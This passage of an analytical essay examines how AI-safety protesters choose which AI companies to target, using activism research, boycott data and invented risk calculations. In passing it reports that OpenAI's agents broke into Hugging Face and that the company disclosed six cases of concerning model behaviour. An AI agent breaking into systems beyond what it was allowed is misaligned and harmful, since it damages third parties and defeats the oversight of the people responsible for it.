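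The study's account of committees resembles another defence of protest, that criticism strengthens a company's safety staff. After PauseAI accused Google of breaking its word, anyone inside Google who wanted the next safety report out on time could point to the trouble caused by the last one. But the campaign may also have weakened colleagues who wanted Google to make a new promise. In the German drug companies that faced protests over genetic engineering, executives who championed biotechnology lost influence to colleagues who could cite the controversy. Someone who persuaded a company to sign a pledge could lose influence in the same way if the pledge becomes an embarrassment. On this reasoning, protest helps staff who want to keep existing commitments more than those who want to add to them.

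### Losing ground to rivals

Careful companies can lose out to less careful ones even without pressure from protesters. Anthropic lost a contract when it refused the Pentagon's terms, which gave OpenAI and Google an opening. Critics of the pickets fear this outcome, but in this case the pressure came from the US government.

Investors can have the same effect. DesJardine, Marti and Durand (2020), in *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms*, studied hedge funds that buy stakes in companies and press them to change. According to the Rotterdam School of Management's *Why activist hedge funds are a problem for CSR* (corporate social responsibility), they examined 506 campaigns between 2000 and 2016. Hedge funds were almost twice as likely to target companies with social responsibility scores two standard deviations above the average as to target their less responsible peers.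 The Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability's *Why activist hedge funds target socially responsible firms* explains that the funds tend to see spending on social responsibility as waste and to cut it back. For example, the chief executive of the food company Danone made it the world's largest B Corporation, a label for companies that balance purpose with profit, and later lost his job under pressure from hedge funds.

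The finding matters more for Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly, and it supports Oliver Habryka's fear that shareholders will press the company to keep its competitive edge. But it doesn't show that protesters add to the danger, because the hedge funds in the study were reacting to what companies did and said about social responsibility, not to pickets. Hedge funds also object to caution, while PauseAI and most of the protesters outside Anthropic want more of it. The effect was weaker in industries where responsible behaviour was common, so a careful developer would be less exposed to hedge funds if its competitors were careful too.

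Protesters could still weaken a careful company directly. The marchers of September 2026 asked employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI to quit, and Anthropic probably has more employees who would consider it. Whether that would make the world less safe depends on what else the protest changes. In the earlier invented example, the careful company had a 30% chance of building extremely powerful AI first, and the risk of catastrophe was 10% if it did and 20% if a rival did, which made the total risk 17%.

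If protests cost the company enough staff and customers to cut its chance of being first to 25%, the total risk rises to 17.5%. If they also push the company to reduce its own risk from 10% to 8%, the total goes back to 17%. If instead the company changes nothing, but rivals feel less hurried because their competitor is weaker and their risk falls from 20% to 19%, the total is 16.75%. A protest that reduces the careful company's lead can therefore help or harm, and which it does may depend on small changes in behaviour that nobody can measure.

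So far there is little sign that protests have reduced Anthropic's lead. Its models were at or near the top of the rankings in September 2026, a year after the first hunger strike outside its office, and its stock market listing went ahead in November with protesters outside.

### Has protest made any AI company drop a promise?

No AI company is known to have withdrawn a safety commitment because of protest. The most important withdrawal came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. None of the reasons it gave involved protesters. Reichstadter had gone on hunger strike against the company five months earlier, but he had demanded that it stop developing AI altogether. The San Francisco marches had not yet begun, and the one that went to Anthropic over the pledge took place nearly a month after the company dropped it.

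OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Meta is the most useful comparison, because no safety protest recorded since mid-2025 had targeted it alone. If pickets were driving companies to retreat from their promises, Meta should have had less reason to do so. Competition is enough to explain all four cases.

Google had the clearest chance to respond to a protest by promising less. When PauseAI accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, Google insisted that it was keeping them and did not renounce them.

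Silence would be harder to detect, because a company that decided against making a promise after seeing how Google was treated would have no reason to say so. xAI's failure to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey could be an example, but its low grades seem a more likely reason than the one march that had stopped at its office.

The same caution applies to changes in the other direction. Anthropic softened its new policy slightly in April 2026, a few weeks after marchers complained about the dropped pledge. Bloggers, researchers and other close observers had been making the same complaint since February, so the timing is weak evidence that the march caused the change.

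The companies' leaders have also kept talking about the danger during the protests. In July 2026, less than three weeks after marchers visited both companies, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed their employees' statement on pacing AI development. By September, Amodei and Sam Altman had called for government action, and the marchers then gave those calls as a reason to come back.

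## Should campaigners pick the company most likely to give in?

Most campaigns fail, so a small group has a reason to pick a company that will probably give in. In McDonnell and colleagues' study of large American companies, only 22.4% of 210 boycotts ended in a concession. A win also gives campaigners an example to show the next company. But a company that concedes easily may be giving up something it hardly values, and if campaigners target the companies most likely to give in, every company has a reason to appear unwilling to concede.

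### Weighing refusal against concession

Luders (2012), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, asked how civil rights campaigners won concessions in Southern towns where white opinion was hostile and opponents had organised against them. He argued that a target tends to give in when disruption costs it more than conceding would. He applied the same comparison to third parties, who can push a target either way.

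Young (2024), a historian of social movements, argues that the civil rights movement won because it hurt white business owners financially. On this account, the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, the boycott of Birmingham businesses in 1963 and many smaller boycotts made segregation more expensive for local owners than integration, so they had to support integration whether or not they agreed with the protesters.

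Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four kinds of target that follow from Luders's comparison.

| Kind of target | Concession cost | Disruption cost | Predicted response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer | Low | Low | Follows local custom | Kinko's, asked to stop buying paper from ancient forests |
| Accommodator | Low | High | Concedes | Birmingham businesses in 1963 |
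| Resister | High | Low | Holds out | Nike, before the late 1990s |
| Vacillator | High | High | Swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression | The government of Northern Ireland in 1968 |

The examples fit roughly. Kinko's, a copy shop chain, decided that the demand matched its own environmental policies and quickly agreed. Birmingham's businesses risked angering white customers by integrating, so conceding was cheap only compared with the boycott.

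A company that looks like a hopeless target can later give in, as Nike did. According to McDonnell and colleagues, activists accused Nike of using sweatshop labour from the 1970s onward, and for a long time it replied that it did not own the factories. In the late 1990s, students protested at more than 40 universities that had contracts with the company. Nike adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 and audited them more than 600 times over the next five years.

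Turner and De Fazio tested the theory on Northern Ireland, where it only partly held. After police beat civil rights marchers in Derry in front of a television crew in October 1968, the government faced pressure from both London and protesters. It also feared losing its loyalist voters. In November it offered a five-point plan that promised fairer housing allocation but left out the movement's central demand of equal votes in local elections, as the theory would predict of a vacillator.

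William Craig, the minister of home affairs, held firm. He banned marches although the police had not advised it, argued against the reforms in front of the British prime minister, and kept opposing the movement after losing his cabinet post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the calculation should also include ideology and emotion. This applies to AI companies too, because many of their leaders believe that the world is safer if their own company stays ahead. A leader who believes that might refuse a demand long after refusing had stopped benefiting the company.

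Turner and De Fazio also follow Luders in working out the costs separately for each demand, because a target can give in on housing but resist on votes. So which AI company is most likely to give in depends on the demand. One company might readily name its outside testers but never agree to stop training.

### Why a soft company faces a bigger demand

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turned this kind of bargaining into a formal model. Campaigners make a demand and promise a reward, such as public praise or a promise to go away, if the company accepts. They threaten harm if it refuses. With π for profit, x₀ for current practice, x_D for the practice demanded, r for the reward and h for the harm, the company concedes only if

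π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

This can be rearranged into Luders's comparison with the reward added, so the harm plus the reward must at least equal the profit lost by conceding.

Some companies will refuse any offer on principle. Campaigners can't tell in advance which ones, so they work with a probability, p, that a company is responsive, meaning that it will concede if the offer is good enough. They have to deliver the reward only if the company concedes and carry out the harm only if it refuses. They will therefore probably never have to spend resources carrying out a threat against a company that is likely to concede. Baron and Diermeier show that campaigners demand more of a company, and threaten it with more harm, when it is more likely to be responsive.

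In one of their examples, the improvement that campaigners demand is

γ(pα + (1 − p)β) ÷ (2η²αβ(1 − p)),

where γ is the value campaigners put on each unit of improvement, η is what each unit costs the company, and α and β measure how expensive it is for campaigners to reward and to harm it. If α and β are 1, γ is 2 and η is 1, these invented values give the following results.

| Chance that the company is responsive | Improvement demanded | Reward | Harm threatened | Campaigners' expected gain |
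|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Campaigners expect to gain 16 times as much from the company most likely to give in as from the one least likely to. They raise their demand until the company is only just willing to accept it, so it loses as much by conceding as by refusing. A company that campaigners think is 80% likely to be responsive loses 4, and one they think is 20% likely to be responsive loses 0.25.

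A soft company therefore has reason to appear hard. Study notes on a later version of the paper, *Baron Diermeier (2006)* (2010), describe an extension in which companies are either hard or soft and each tells campaigners which it is. Any soft company can claim to be hard, so campaigners should give more weight to its past refusals. The Starbucks managers who worried about looking like an "easy target" understood this. An AI company might likewise refuse a harmless request to discourage larger ones.

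The expected gain also depends on how much it costs the company to concede. If each unit of improvement costs the company twice as much, the gain falls to a quarter. A company that is 80% likely to be responsive is then worth no more to campaigners than one that is 50% likely and has the lower cost. Even if Anthropic is more willing to listen than Google, a demand that slows AI development costs Anthropic more, relative to its size, because Google also sells advertising.

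AI protesters have neglected the reward in the model. A company has little reason to concede if the protests will continue anyway. Another revision of the study notes, *Baron Diermeier (2006)* (2011), makes the same point about companies that improve before anyone has protested. Improving protects them only if campaigners can commit to leaving them alone or will move on to another target. Elliot Callender did offer Anthropic a clear reward, since meeting any one of his conditions would end his hunger strike. PauseAI asked Google for better safety reports while saying that its ultimate goal was a moratorium, so Google could reasonably have expected the next demand to be larger.

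### Do activists really prefer soft targets?

Researchers have disagreed about whether activists target the companies most likely to give in. Some argue that activists pick companies that have given way before, because those take little effort to move. Others argue that they pick the most stubborn companies, because an unyielding opponent makes supporters angry enough to turn out. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argued that both are right. They expected activists to target the most receptive and the most resistant companies more than those in between, and tested this on 300 large companies over fifteen years.

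The averages in the 2015 study by McDonnell and colleagues follow that pattern. They classified each company, for each year, as resistant (a receptivity score below zero), neutral (zero) or receptive (above zero).

| Record with activists | Company-years | Boycotts per year | Resolutions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 304 | 0.22 | 1.46 |
| Neutral | 3,654 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Receptive | 1,130 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

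Receptive companies faced about twice as many resolutions as neutral ones, and resistant companies faced nearly five times as many. The differences were larger for boycotts, with receptive and resistant companies facing almost three and seven times as many as neutral ones, respectively.

These averages don't adjust for differences between companies. Neutral companies were smaller and got less press coverage, which would keep activists away whatever the companies' record. The neutral group must also include companies that had never received a resolution, because the categories cover 5,088 of a possible 5,100 company-years. Some of those companies look neutral only because activists had never challenged them. The gap between receptive and resistant companies is more informative, because activists had challenged companies in both groups. It suggests that resistance attracts more protest than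 receptiveness does, though size and prominence may explain some of the gap.

McDonnell and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three groups in outside raters' views of their social responsibility, so a good reputation is a poor guide to who will give in. Protesters who choose Anthropic because it is careful may be assuming that it is also receptive, but its record with protesters gives little support for that. It did not answer the hunger strikers of 2025, whereas Google, which is less known for caution, did eventually say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

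A company's willingness to give in can also change faster than its reputation for caution. Baron and Diermeier quote the journalist Alan Murray on why big American banks gave in to environmental campaigners in the early 2000s. The banks had just come through three years of scandal, he wrote, and had "neither the courage nor the credibility" to resist. The campaign had begun two years before the scandals became public. OpenAI may similarly have become more likely to give in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a protester who dismissed the company as a target in 2025 would have reason to reconsider.

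### One company at a time

The Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, ran the campaign against the banks and an earlier one against logging in ancient forests. Baron and Diermeier use both campaigns to show how one concession can help a group win the next.

The group started with the timber companies' customers, because firms such as Boise Cascade sold to other businesses and had no public image to damage. Among the home improvement chains, it chose Home Depot because that was the largest and fastest-growing and had a strong brand. Once Home Depot had agreed to phase out timber from ancient forests, the group turned to Lowe's, which catered more to women. The group knew that women were more sympathetic to its cause and made most decisions about home remodelling, so it prepared advertisements aimed at them. Lowe's agreed before any of the advertisements had run.

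Without these customers, Boise Cascade stood to lose part of its market, and it agreed to stop logging in ancient forests. The group then targeted another timber company, Weyerhaeuser, and persuaded the grocery chain Trader Joe's to stop buying Weyerhaeuser's paper products.

Choosing Home Depot doesn't fit the idea that campaigners should start with the company most likely to give in. The group took on the most important company in the trade, presumably because a win there would impress the others most. Its second win was easy because it had already won against Home Depot.

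The bank campaign shows another way a concession can spread. After Citigroup agreed to the group's demands on lending to damaging projects, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, and urge them to make similar changes. The group accepted. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company that has conceded earns less than rivals that have not, so it wants them to concede too. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman's calls for government action in 2026 can be read similarly, because a rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of being careful.

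Companies may also improve without facing a campaign themselves. According to the 2010 notes, companies in the same industry can end up competing to improve so that campaigners will target another company, and this race can produce more change overall than a campaign against a single company. The competition resembles a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only what the runner-up offered. If one company would improve by up to 8 units to escape a campaign and its rival by up to 5, the first needs to improve by only a little over 5.

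A race among companies to improve depends on campaigners targeting whichever company has done least. If campaigners always pick the company most likely to give in, and companies think that improving makes them look like easy targets, no company will want to improve first. So a campaign can begin with a company that is likely to give in, but once that company has conceded, it has to move on to more resistant ones.

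### What changes when the product is AI

The forest campaigners could move on to another timber buyer if one refused, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. A group that fails at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI has already tried the three with the best safety grades. However, because there are so few developers, one concession covers a large part of the industry.

The small number of companies makes it easier to compare targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five developers. The one most likely to give in has a 60% chance of agreeing to let outsiders test every model before release. If it agrees, each of the other four has a 10% chance of following, because nobody finds its agreement surprising. A harder target has a 15% chance of agreeing, but each of the others would then have a 50% chance of following. On average, 0.84 companies agree if campaigners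 start with the easier target (0.6 × 1.4) and 0.45 if they start with the harder one (0.15 × 3). The harder target is the better choice only if its own chance of agreeing is above 28%.

With those numbers, campaigners should start with the soft company even if no other company followed it, since 0.6 is still more than 0.45. The calculation changes if the soft company already does most of what they ask. If it would have adopted the tests anyway, the campaign gains almost nothing there, and a 15% chance of changing a company that would not otherwise have adopted them is worth more.

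A demand to stop AI development is harder to win because it threatens a company's main business. Home Depot could give up timber from ancient forests and still sell other timber, paint and power tools. A company that specializes in AI would have nothing comparable to fall back on if it stopped training new models.

Targeting companies one at a time also works against a halt. Home Depot and Lowe's each reduced the market for the timber when they stopped buying it, but if one AI company stops, its customers can move to its competitors. If five companies share a $100 billion annual market equally, the first to stop loses $20 billion a year. If the other four split that equally, each gains $5 billion, and the next to stop would lose $25 billion.

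| Companies that have already stopped | What the next company gives up by stopping |
|---|---|
| None | $20 billion |
| One | $25 billion |
| Two | $33 billion |
| Three | $50 billion |
| Four | $100 billion |

Each company that gives in makes the others harder to win over, even if it was the easiest target. The example exaggerates this effect, because some customers would keep using older models for a while, but it would still exist as long as customers can switch.

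Outside testing could instead become easier to win with each company that accepts it. Suppose testing costs each company $100 million, and a company that refuses loses $60 million in contracts for every rival that accepts. Campaigners would have to press the first two companies. The third would lose $120 million by refusing, so it should accept without being pressed, as should the fourth and fifth. This is much closer to what happened with Lowe's. It would work only if customers cared whether outsiders had tested the model, and campaigners could try to make them care by asking large buyers to require testing.

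In Luders's terms, a developer is a resister when a few dozen people ask it to halt, and a picket outside its door barely changes that. It is a conformer when they ask it to publish a report that its rivals already publish, and it may agree for that reason. To make it an accommodator on outside testing, campaigners would have to raise the disruption cost from a small amount to one that managers notice, perhaps $100 million in the example above. The forest campaigners organised up to 100 demonstrations in the United States and abroad in a single "day of action", while the rally outside Anthropic on the day of its listing drew a little over 100 people.

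Winning a small demand may achieve little. Craig proposed moving powers from Northern Ireland's local councils to the central government, which would have made equal votes in council elections worth much less. Similarly, an AI company could agree to outside testing but give the testers only a few days and little access, or do its riskiest work on internal models that the agreement doesn't cover. PauseAI's demand that Google say who tests its models, and when, helps with the problem of limited testing but not with the problem of uncovered internal models.

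A partial concession can also divide the people who asked for it. After the five-point plan of 1968, the moderate civil rights association in Northern Ireland called a truce, while a student-led group planned a march that Turner and De Fazio say helped to radicalise the conflict. PauseAI and Stop AI are already divided over tactics and aims. If Anthropic granted PauseAI a request about testing, Stop AI would probably keep protesting at the company's offices, so PauseAI could not promise the end to protests that makes conceding worthwhile. It could offer public credit and promise to take the same demand to Anthropic's rivals next.

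### Suppliers, customers and investors

Campaigners can avoid a stubborn company by pressing someone it depends on. The chapter *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* models a choice between two possible targets. When the two companies are in different industries, activists in the model tend to focus on the one with the weaker reputation or the one that cares more about its reputation. This explains why campaigners so often target a well-known shop rather than the suppliers that do the damage.

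The two reasons point to different AI developers, since xAI has the weaker reputation for safety but Anthropic probably cares more about its own. The chapter adds that activists choosing between rivals in one industry must also consider how closely they compete. When products differ a lot, each company's own characteristics tend to determine which is the better target. Leading AI models are fairly easy to swap, so a campaigner also needs to consider what the losing company's customers will do.

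Campaigners usually choose a secondary target because the primary one has no public face, as with timber companies. That reason is weak in AI, because OpenAI's ChatGPT is famous enough for people to organise a consumer boycott of it. Suppliers still matter, because a few of them serve nearly every developer. If campaigners persuaded a chipmaker to cap its sales to every developer, no developer would gain from a rival's restraint.

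Pull the Plug has protested against Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, but the protesters did not ask for that. In October 2026 Formosa Deportiva republished a report about the group that Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits to the Guardian. Four members planned to disrupt a dinner at London's Claremont hotel, where a senior Nvidia executive was speaking. Two of them unfurled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" and "Pull the plug on Palantir" until staff wrestled them out. A bartender new to direct action filmed it for Instagram. Hundreds of people also rallied outside the London headquarters of Palantir, which sells surveillance and data analysis technology and uses AI for tasks such as planning military missions.

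The slogans presented both companies as part of the problem. In the reported accounts, nobody asked Nvidia to stop supplying a particular developer or Palantir to stop buying from one. Both companies were therefore targets in their own right, and the protests made sense mainly as a way of reaching the public. The bartender said she wanted to show other people they were not powerless. The group had already reached the public in September, when a member climbed onto a chair at an AI conference and made a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram and coverage in the Washington Post.

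Greenpeace also had its own complaint against Nvidia when its protesters interrupted a speech by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Berlin on 21 October. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang Nvidia GTC keynote disrupted by Greenpeace protest* reports that they asked about environmental destruction and about Nvidia chips found in Russian drones. Nvidia had earlier said that the chips were consumer products, which it did not sell in Russia and whose resale it could not track. Huang told the protesters, "I'll talk to you later." Controls on resale would cost Nvidia little compared with its main business, so a demand for them has some chance of success. Refusing to supply AI developers would mean giving up that main business, so Nvidia would resist that demand as firmly as the developers themselves.

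Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, objects to direct action whoever the target is. He called it "extremely counterproductive" and predicted that it would let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. He was talking about tactics such as gluing oneself to roads, and a banner at a dinner is much milder. His worry is more serious for secondary targets, because bystanders are less likely to see why someone is disrupting a company that doesn't build the technology. Baron and Diermeier's extreme case is Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a radical animal rights group that tried to close a British animal testing company. It targeted the company's bank, insurance broker and auditor, and even local taxi firms.

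Amazon looks like a better secondary target for a campaign about Anthropic. Ordinary shoppers know it, and as a large investor it could ask for outside testing without giving up much. It would be much less willing to ask Anthropic to stop developing AI, since that would destroy the value of its stake.

AI companies' customers could be even easier to persuade. A hospital, bank or government department that buys an AI model already asks suppliers for many assurances, so requiring a report from an independent tester would add little to its costs. The demand also resembles the one Home Depot accepted, which only required it to be more selective about a product it kept selling.

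Campaigners who want to reach investors need different tactics. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, 2016) compared several kinds of activist and found that protests and boycotts were associated with more media attention. Lawsuits and shareholder votes got little coverage but were associated with investors seeing the company as a greater risk. Even if Coxon was right that it makes no difference whether people invest in Anthropic, shareholders gain the right to question the company.

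Shareholders' right to file resolutions is limited. During the period that McDonnell and colleagues studied, a shareholder needed to have held at least $2,000 of stock for at least a year to file one. Boards didn't have to obey the result, and only four of the 1,181 social resolutions filed at the 250 largest American companies between 2006 and 2014 won a majority. Most of the value lay in the bargaining before the vote. In 2003, for example, Gillette agreed to a request about environmental risk, and the shareholders withdrew their resolution. Such agreements were uncommon when shareholders asked a company to publish something new. McDonnell and colleagues found 194 resolutions asking for a report on social responsibility, many of them at companies that already published one, and only three cases in which a company issued its first report the following year.

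Campaigners could already try filing shareholder resolutions at Alphabet and Meta, which have been listed for years. At Anthropic, anyone who bought shares at the listing would have had to wait until at least November 2027 to file one, even under the old one-year rule.

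## What is gained by targeting the firms seen as racing hardest?

Some activists think protests should target the AI companies that race hardest or take the least care, and to them OpenAI is an obvious first target. Customers can also put pressure on a company, and OpenAI has more of them to lose than its competitors do. The best test of this view so far is the consumer boycott OpenAI faced in early 2026, although that boycott was about politics and weapons rather than extinction.

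### The case for starting with the worst offender

A picket is a public accusation, and people generally expect accusers to start with the worst offender. A passer-by who sees a crowd outside Anthropic and nobody outside xAI could reasonably conclude that Anthropic is more dangerous, though the Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic C+ and xAI F. On this view, protesters who pick Anthropic because it might listen mislead the public about who is to blame.

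One reply is that building AI is worse if you know the dangers. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher jailed after blockading OpenAI, called it "unconscionable" that chief executives know the dangers and build AI anyway. But this argument counts equally against Anthropic and OpenAI, whose heads both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. It also implies that a company is less blameworthy if it never looked into the risk.

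Targeting the worst offender is also easier to explain to bystanders. Michaël Trazzi gave five reasons why Guido Reichstadter was right to hold his hunger strike at Anthropic, which is more than a bystander is likely to hear.

The strategic argument is that pressure does the most good where the risk is greatest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company and a careless one each have a 30% chance of building extremely powerful AI first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company does so and 20% if the careless one does. A campaign that gets the careful company to cut its risk by a fifth lowers the total risk by 0.6 percentage points, while the same success at the careless company lowers it by 1.2 points. On these numbers, targeting the careful company does more good only if it is more than twice as likely to agree.

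A protest can also send customers and recruits from the careless company to the careful one. If that shifts 5 percentage points of the chance of being first to the careful company, the total risk falls by 0.5 points. Managers at the careful company would also see that caution wins business, whereas critics fear they would learn the opposite from pickets at Anthropic.

These gains are smaller when the companies are similar. If the two risks are 10% and 11%, the same shift lowers the total by only 0.05 percentage points. OpenAI's overall safety score is close to Anthropic's, so moving customers between those two may achieve little. xAI's score is far lower, which leaves much more room for improvement.

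### The Pentagon contract

In late February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over military use of Anthropic's models, which the company would not allow to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Euronews (2026) reported that President Donald Trump said he would direct federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 27 February, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

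About three dozen people gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco office on Tuesday 3 March. They chanted against a "robot war" and chalked "Quit your job!", according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Two days later the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave military contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's AI.

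Some of the protesters came partly to support Anthropic. River Bellamy, a software engineer, was most worried about the government's retaliation against the company, and several protesters were already loyal users of its chatbot, Claude. Others came because of concerns about data centres, billionaires or jobs, and David Krueger told them that AI would kill everybody. Platformer doubted that the protesters formed a coalition.

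The companies differed less than protesters suggested in their chants. Anthropic had recently entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms, and Dario Amodei said he objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough to run them. One protester had switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, although Google still had a Pentagon contract.

### Why QuitGPT chose one product

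The QuitGPT boycott began before the Pentagon dispute. Its organisers, who describe themselves as democracy activists, told the nonprofit Psst.org in *Raving Against the Machine* that they started it when they learned that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. QuitGPT puts the gift at $25 million. It also objects that the US immigration agency ICE screens job applicants with a tool that runs on an OpenAI model, though TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* calls this connection "tenuous". Another complaint is about a political fund of more than $125 million that attacks politicians who try to regulate AI. QuitGPT says OpenAI is the fund's top contributor.

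QuitGPT agreed on its website that Elon Musk's AI company was "way worse", but said hardly anyone used its chatbot, Grok. The campaign therefore targeted the company where it expected to have the most effect, not the one it thought worst. It underestimated Grok's use in the United States. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a March data brief from Apptopia, gave Grok more than 15% of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps there, compared with nearly 4% for Claude.

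The historian Rutger Bregman made the fullest strategic argument, in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. He argued that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, and compared OpenAI to the bus company in Montgomery in 1955. OpenAI was losing money quickly, investors were watching its subscriber numbers, and equally good chatbots were available. He thought earlier calls to quit Facebook had failed because people would have lost their photos and friends.

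Bregman asked readers to cancel their subscriptions, delete the free app, try another chatbot and tell someone why. The organisers said they would end the boycott once OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and the industry's political funds, and the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

### How many people left ChatGPT?

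QuitGPT's figures are much larger than those outsiders have confirmed. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses data from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, and Fox 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gives ChatGPT's total audience.

| QuitGPT's claim | Nearest outside figure |
|---|---|
| Uninstalls rose almost 600% after the deal | Up 295% in the US on 28 February; daily average up 200% over four days (Lee) |
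| 4.5 million people joined | More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week (Fox 13) |
| It directly caused over 200,000 cancelled subscriptions | No outside count |

Not all of the 4.5 million quit. By June QuitGPT was claiming four million, a total based on signatures, social media shares and app usage data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Even if all 4.5 million had quit, they would be about 0.5% of weekly users.

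The number of people using ChatGPT barely changed at first. Lee found that the app's daily users in the US fell 13% on the Saturday after the deal and 5% on the Sunday, but were only 2% lower than a week earlier. Most of the drop was therefore probably the usual weekend lull. Visits to the website fell more, by 17% week on week. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose 3% on the Monday.

The backlash lasted longer than one weekend. ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). ChatGPT's share of US daily users among the seven apps fell from 42% in February to 38.7% in March, but it had been falling for months. Claude's share changed more clearly, rising from roughly 4% to 10% in a month, according to the April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

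Claude's rise supports the idea that a careful company gains by comparison. Claude first reached the top of the US App Store on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal. But Apptopia had credited Claude's early growth largely to a better product and advertising, so the dispute probably sped up a rise that was already under way.

If QuitGPT did cause 200,000 cancellations and each subscriber paid $20 a month, OpenAI lost $48 million in annual revenue. That is far more than a blocked doorway would cost the company, but only about 0.2% of the $25 billion annual revenue rate it had reached by the end of February.

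### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed the wording of its contract within three days. On Monday 2 March it added language to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

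The concession was limited. The new clause, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*, prohibits only intentional surveillance. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that nobody had formally signed it as of 3 March. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messages only raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted. The additions did not cover autonomous weapons or political donations, and QuitGPT was still campaigning in June.

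The crowd at the office can't have caused the change, because it arrived the day after OpenAI announced it. The uninstalls came early enough to have influenced the decision, but so did criticism from the press and OpenAI's own staff. Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because its leaders "cared about placating employees", though he later apologised for the memo and said it did not reflect his considered views.

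The episode suggests that OpenAI gives way quickly when a demand is easy to meet and the complaint is widely reported. The new wording did not lose it any sales, and the government had not stated any objection to it. Google, by contrast, took five months to say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the boycott means for AI safety protesters

Most people who left ChatGPT were reacting to familiar wrongs, such as spying, killing and buying political influence, which they could object to without a theory of how AI could escape control. QuitGPT says it is not an anti-AI movement. Its success is therefore weak evidence that consumers would punish OpenAI for building dangerous systems.

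Anthropic's gains are evidence against the idea that targeting its rivals rewards safety commitments. On 24 February, a new policy loosened the company's commitment most relevant to extinction by removing its general pledge to pause. Three days later, customers began rewarding Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. They may not have known about the policy, but in that case their choices gave Anthropic no reason to restore the pledge.

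Bregman's rule also works against anyone who wants a halt. Leaving ChatGPT is easy because Claude and Gemini do the same job, so the money a boycott takes from OpenAI mostly goes to other companies building more powerful AI. To slow the whole industry, a boycott would have to cover the substitutes too, and then it would no longer be easy. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) proposed such a boycott in September, after Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, argued for it on safety grounds but said he did not worry much about extinction himself.

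Safety protesters and QuitGPT both want AI companies to stop paying for campaigns against AI laws. A company that stopped would give up no models or customers, and regulation would have a better chance. The two groups can also cooperate, since QuitGPT members joined the march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March, according to Futurism.

Since then, OpenAI's conduct has also given safety protesters grounds for complaint. Mediafax's *Extincția este pe masă* reported that the September march took place after the company disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. With these cases and the Hugging Face break-in, protesters can blame OpenAI for things that have happened and no longer need to rely on forecasts.

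### Why xAI and Meta see so few pickets

xAI and Meta have each been a stop on one safety march since mid-2025, while OpenAI was a stop on four and had rallies of its own. If protest followed the safety grades, xAI would have seen the most.

A protest at xAI would tell people little they don't already know. Grok produced antisemitic and racist answers in 2025, and several senior researchers left, according to The Decoder's *Musk's xAI reports 64 million monthly Grok users, far behind ChatGPT*. Platformer's *Grok is on the rocks* described a series of "comical, unforced errors". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 people already think xAI is careless, while 20 think so of Google DeepMind. A protest that convinces half of the rest changes 10 minds about xAI and 40 about DeepMind. The people who still use Grok are also probably the least bothered by its reputation.

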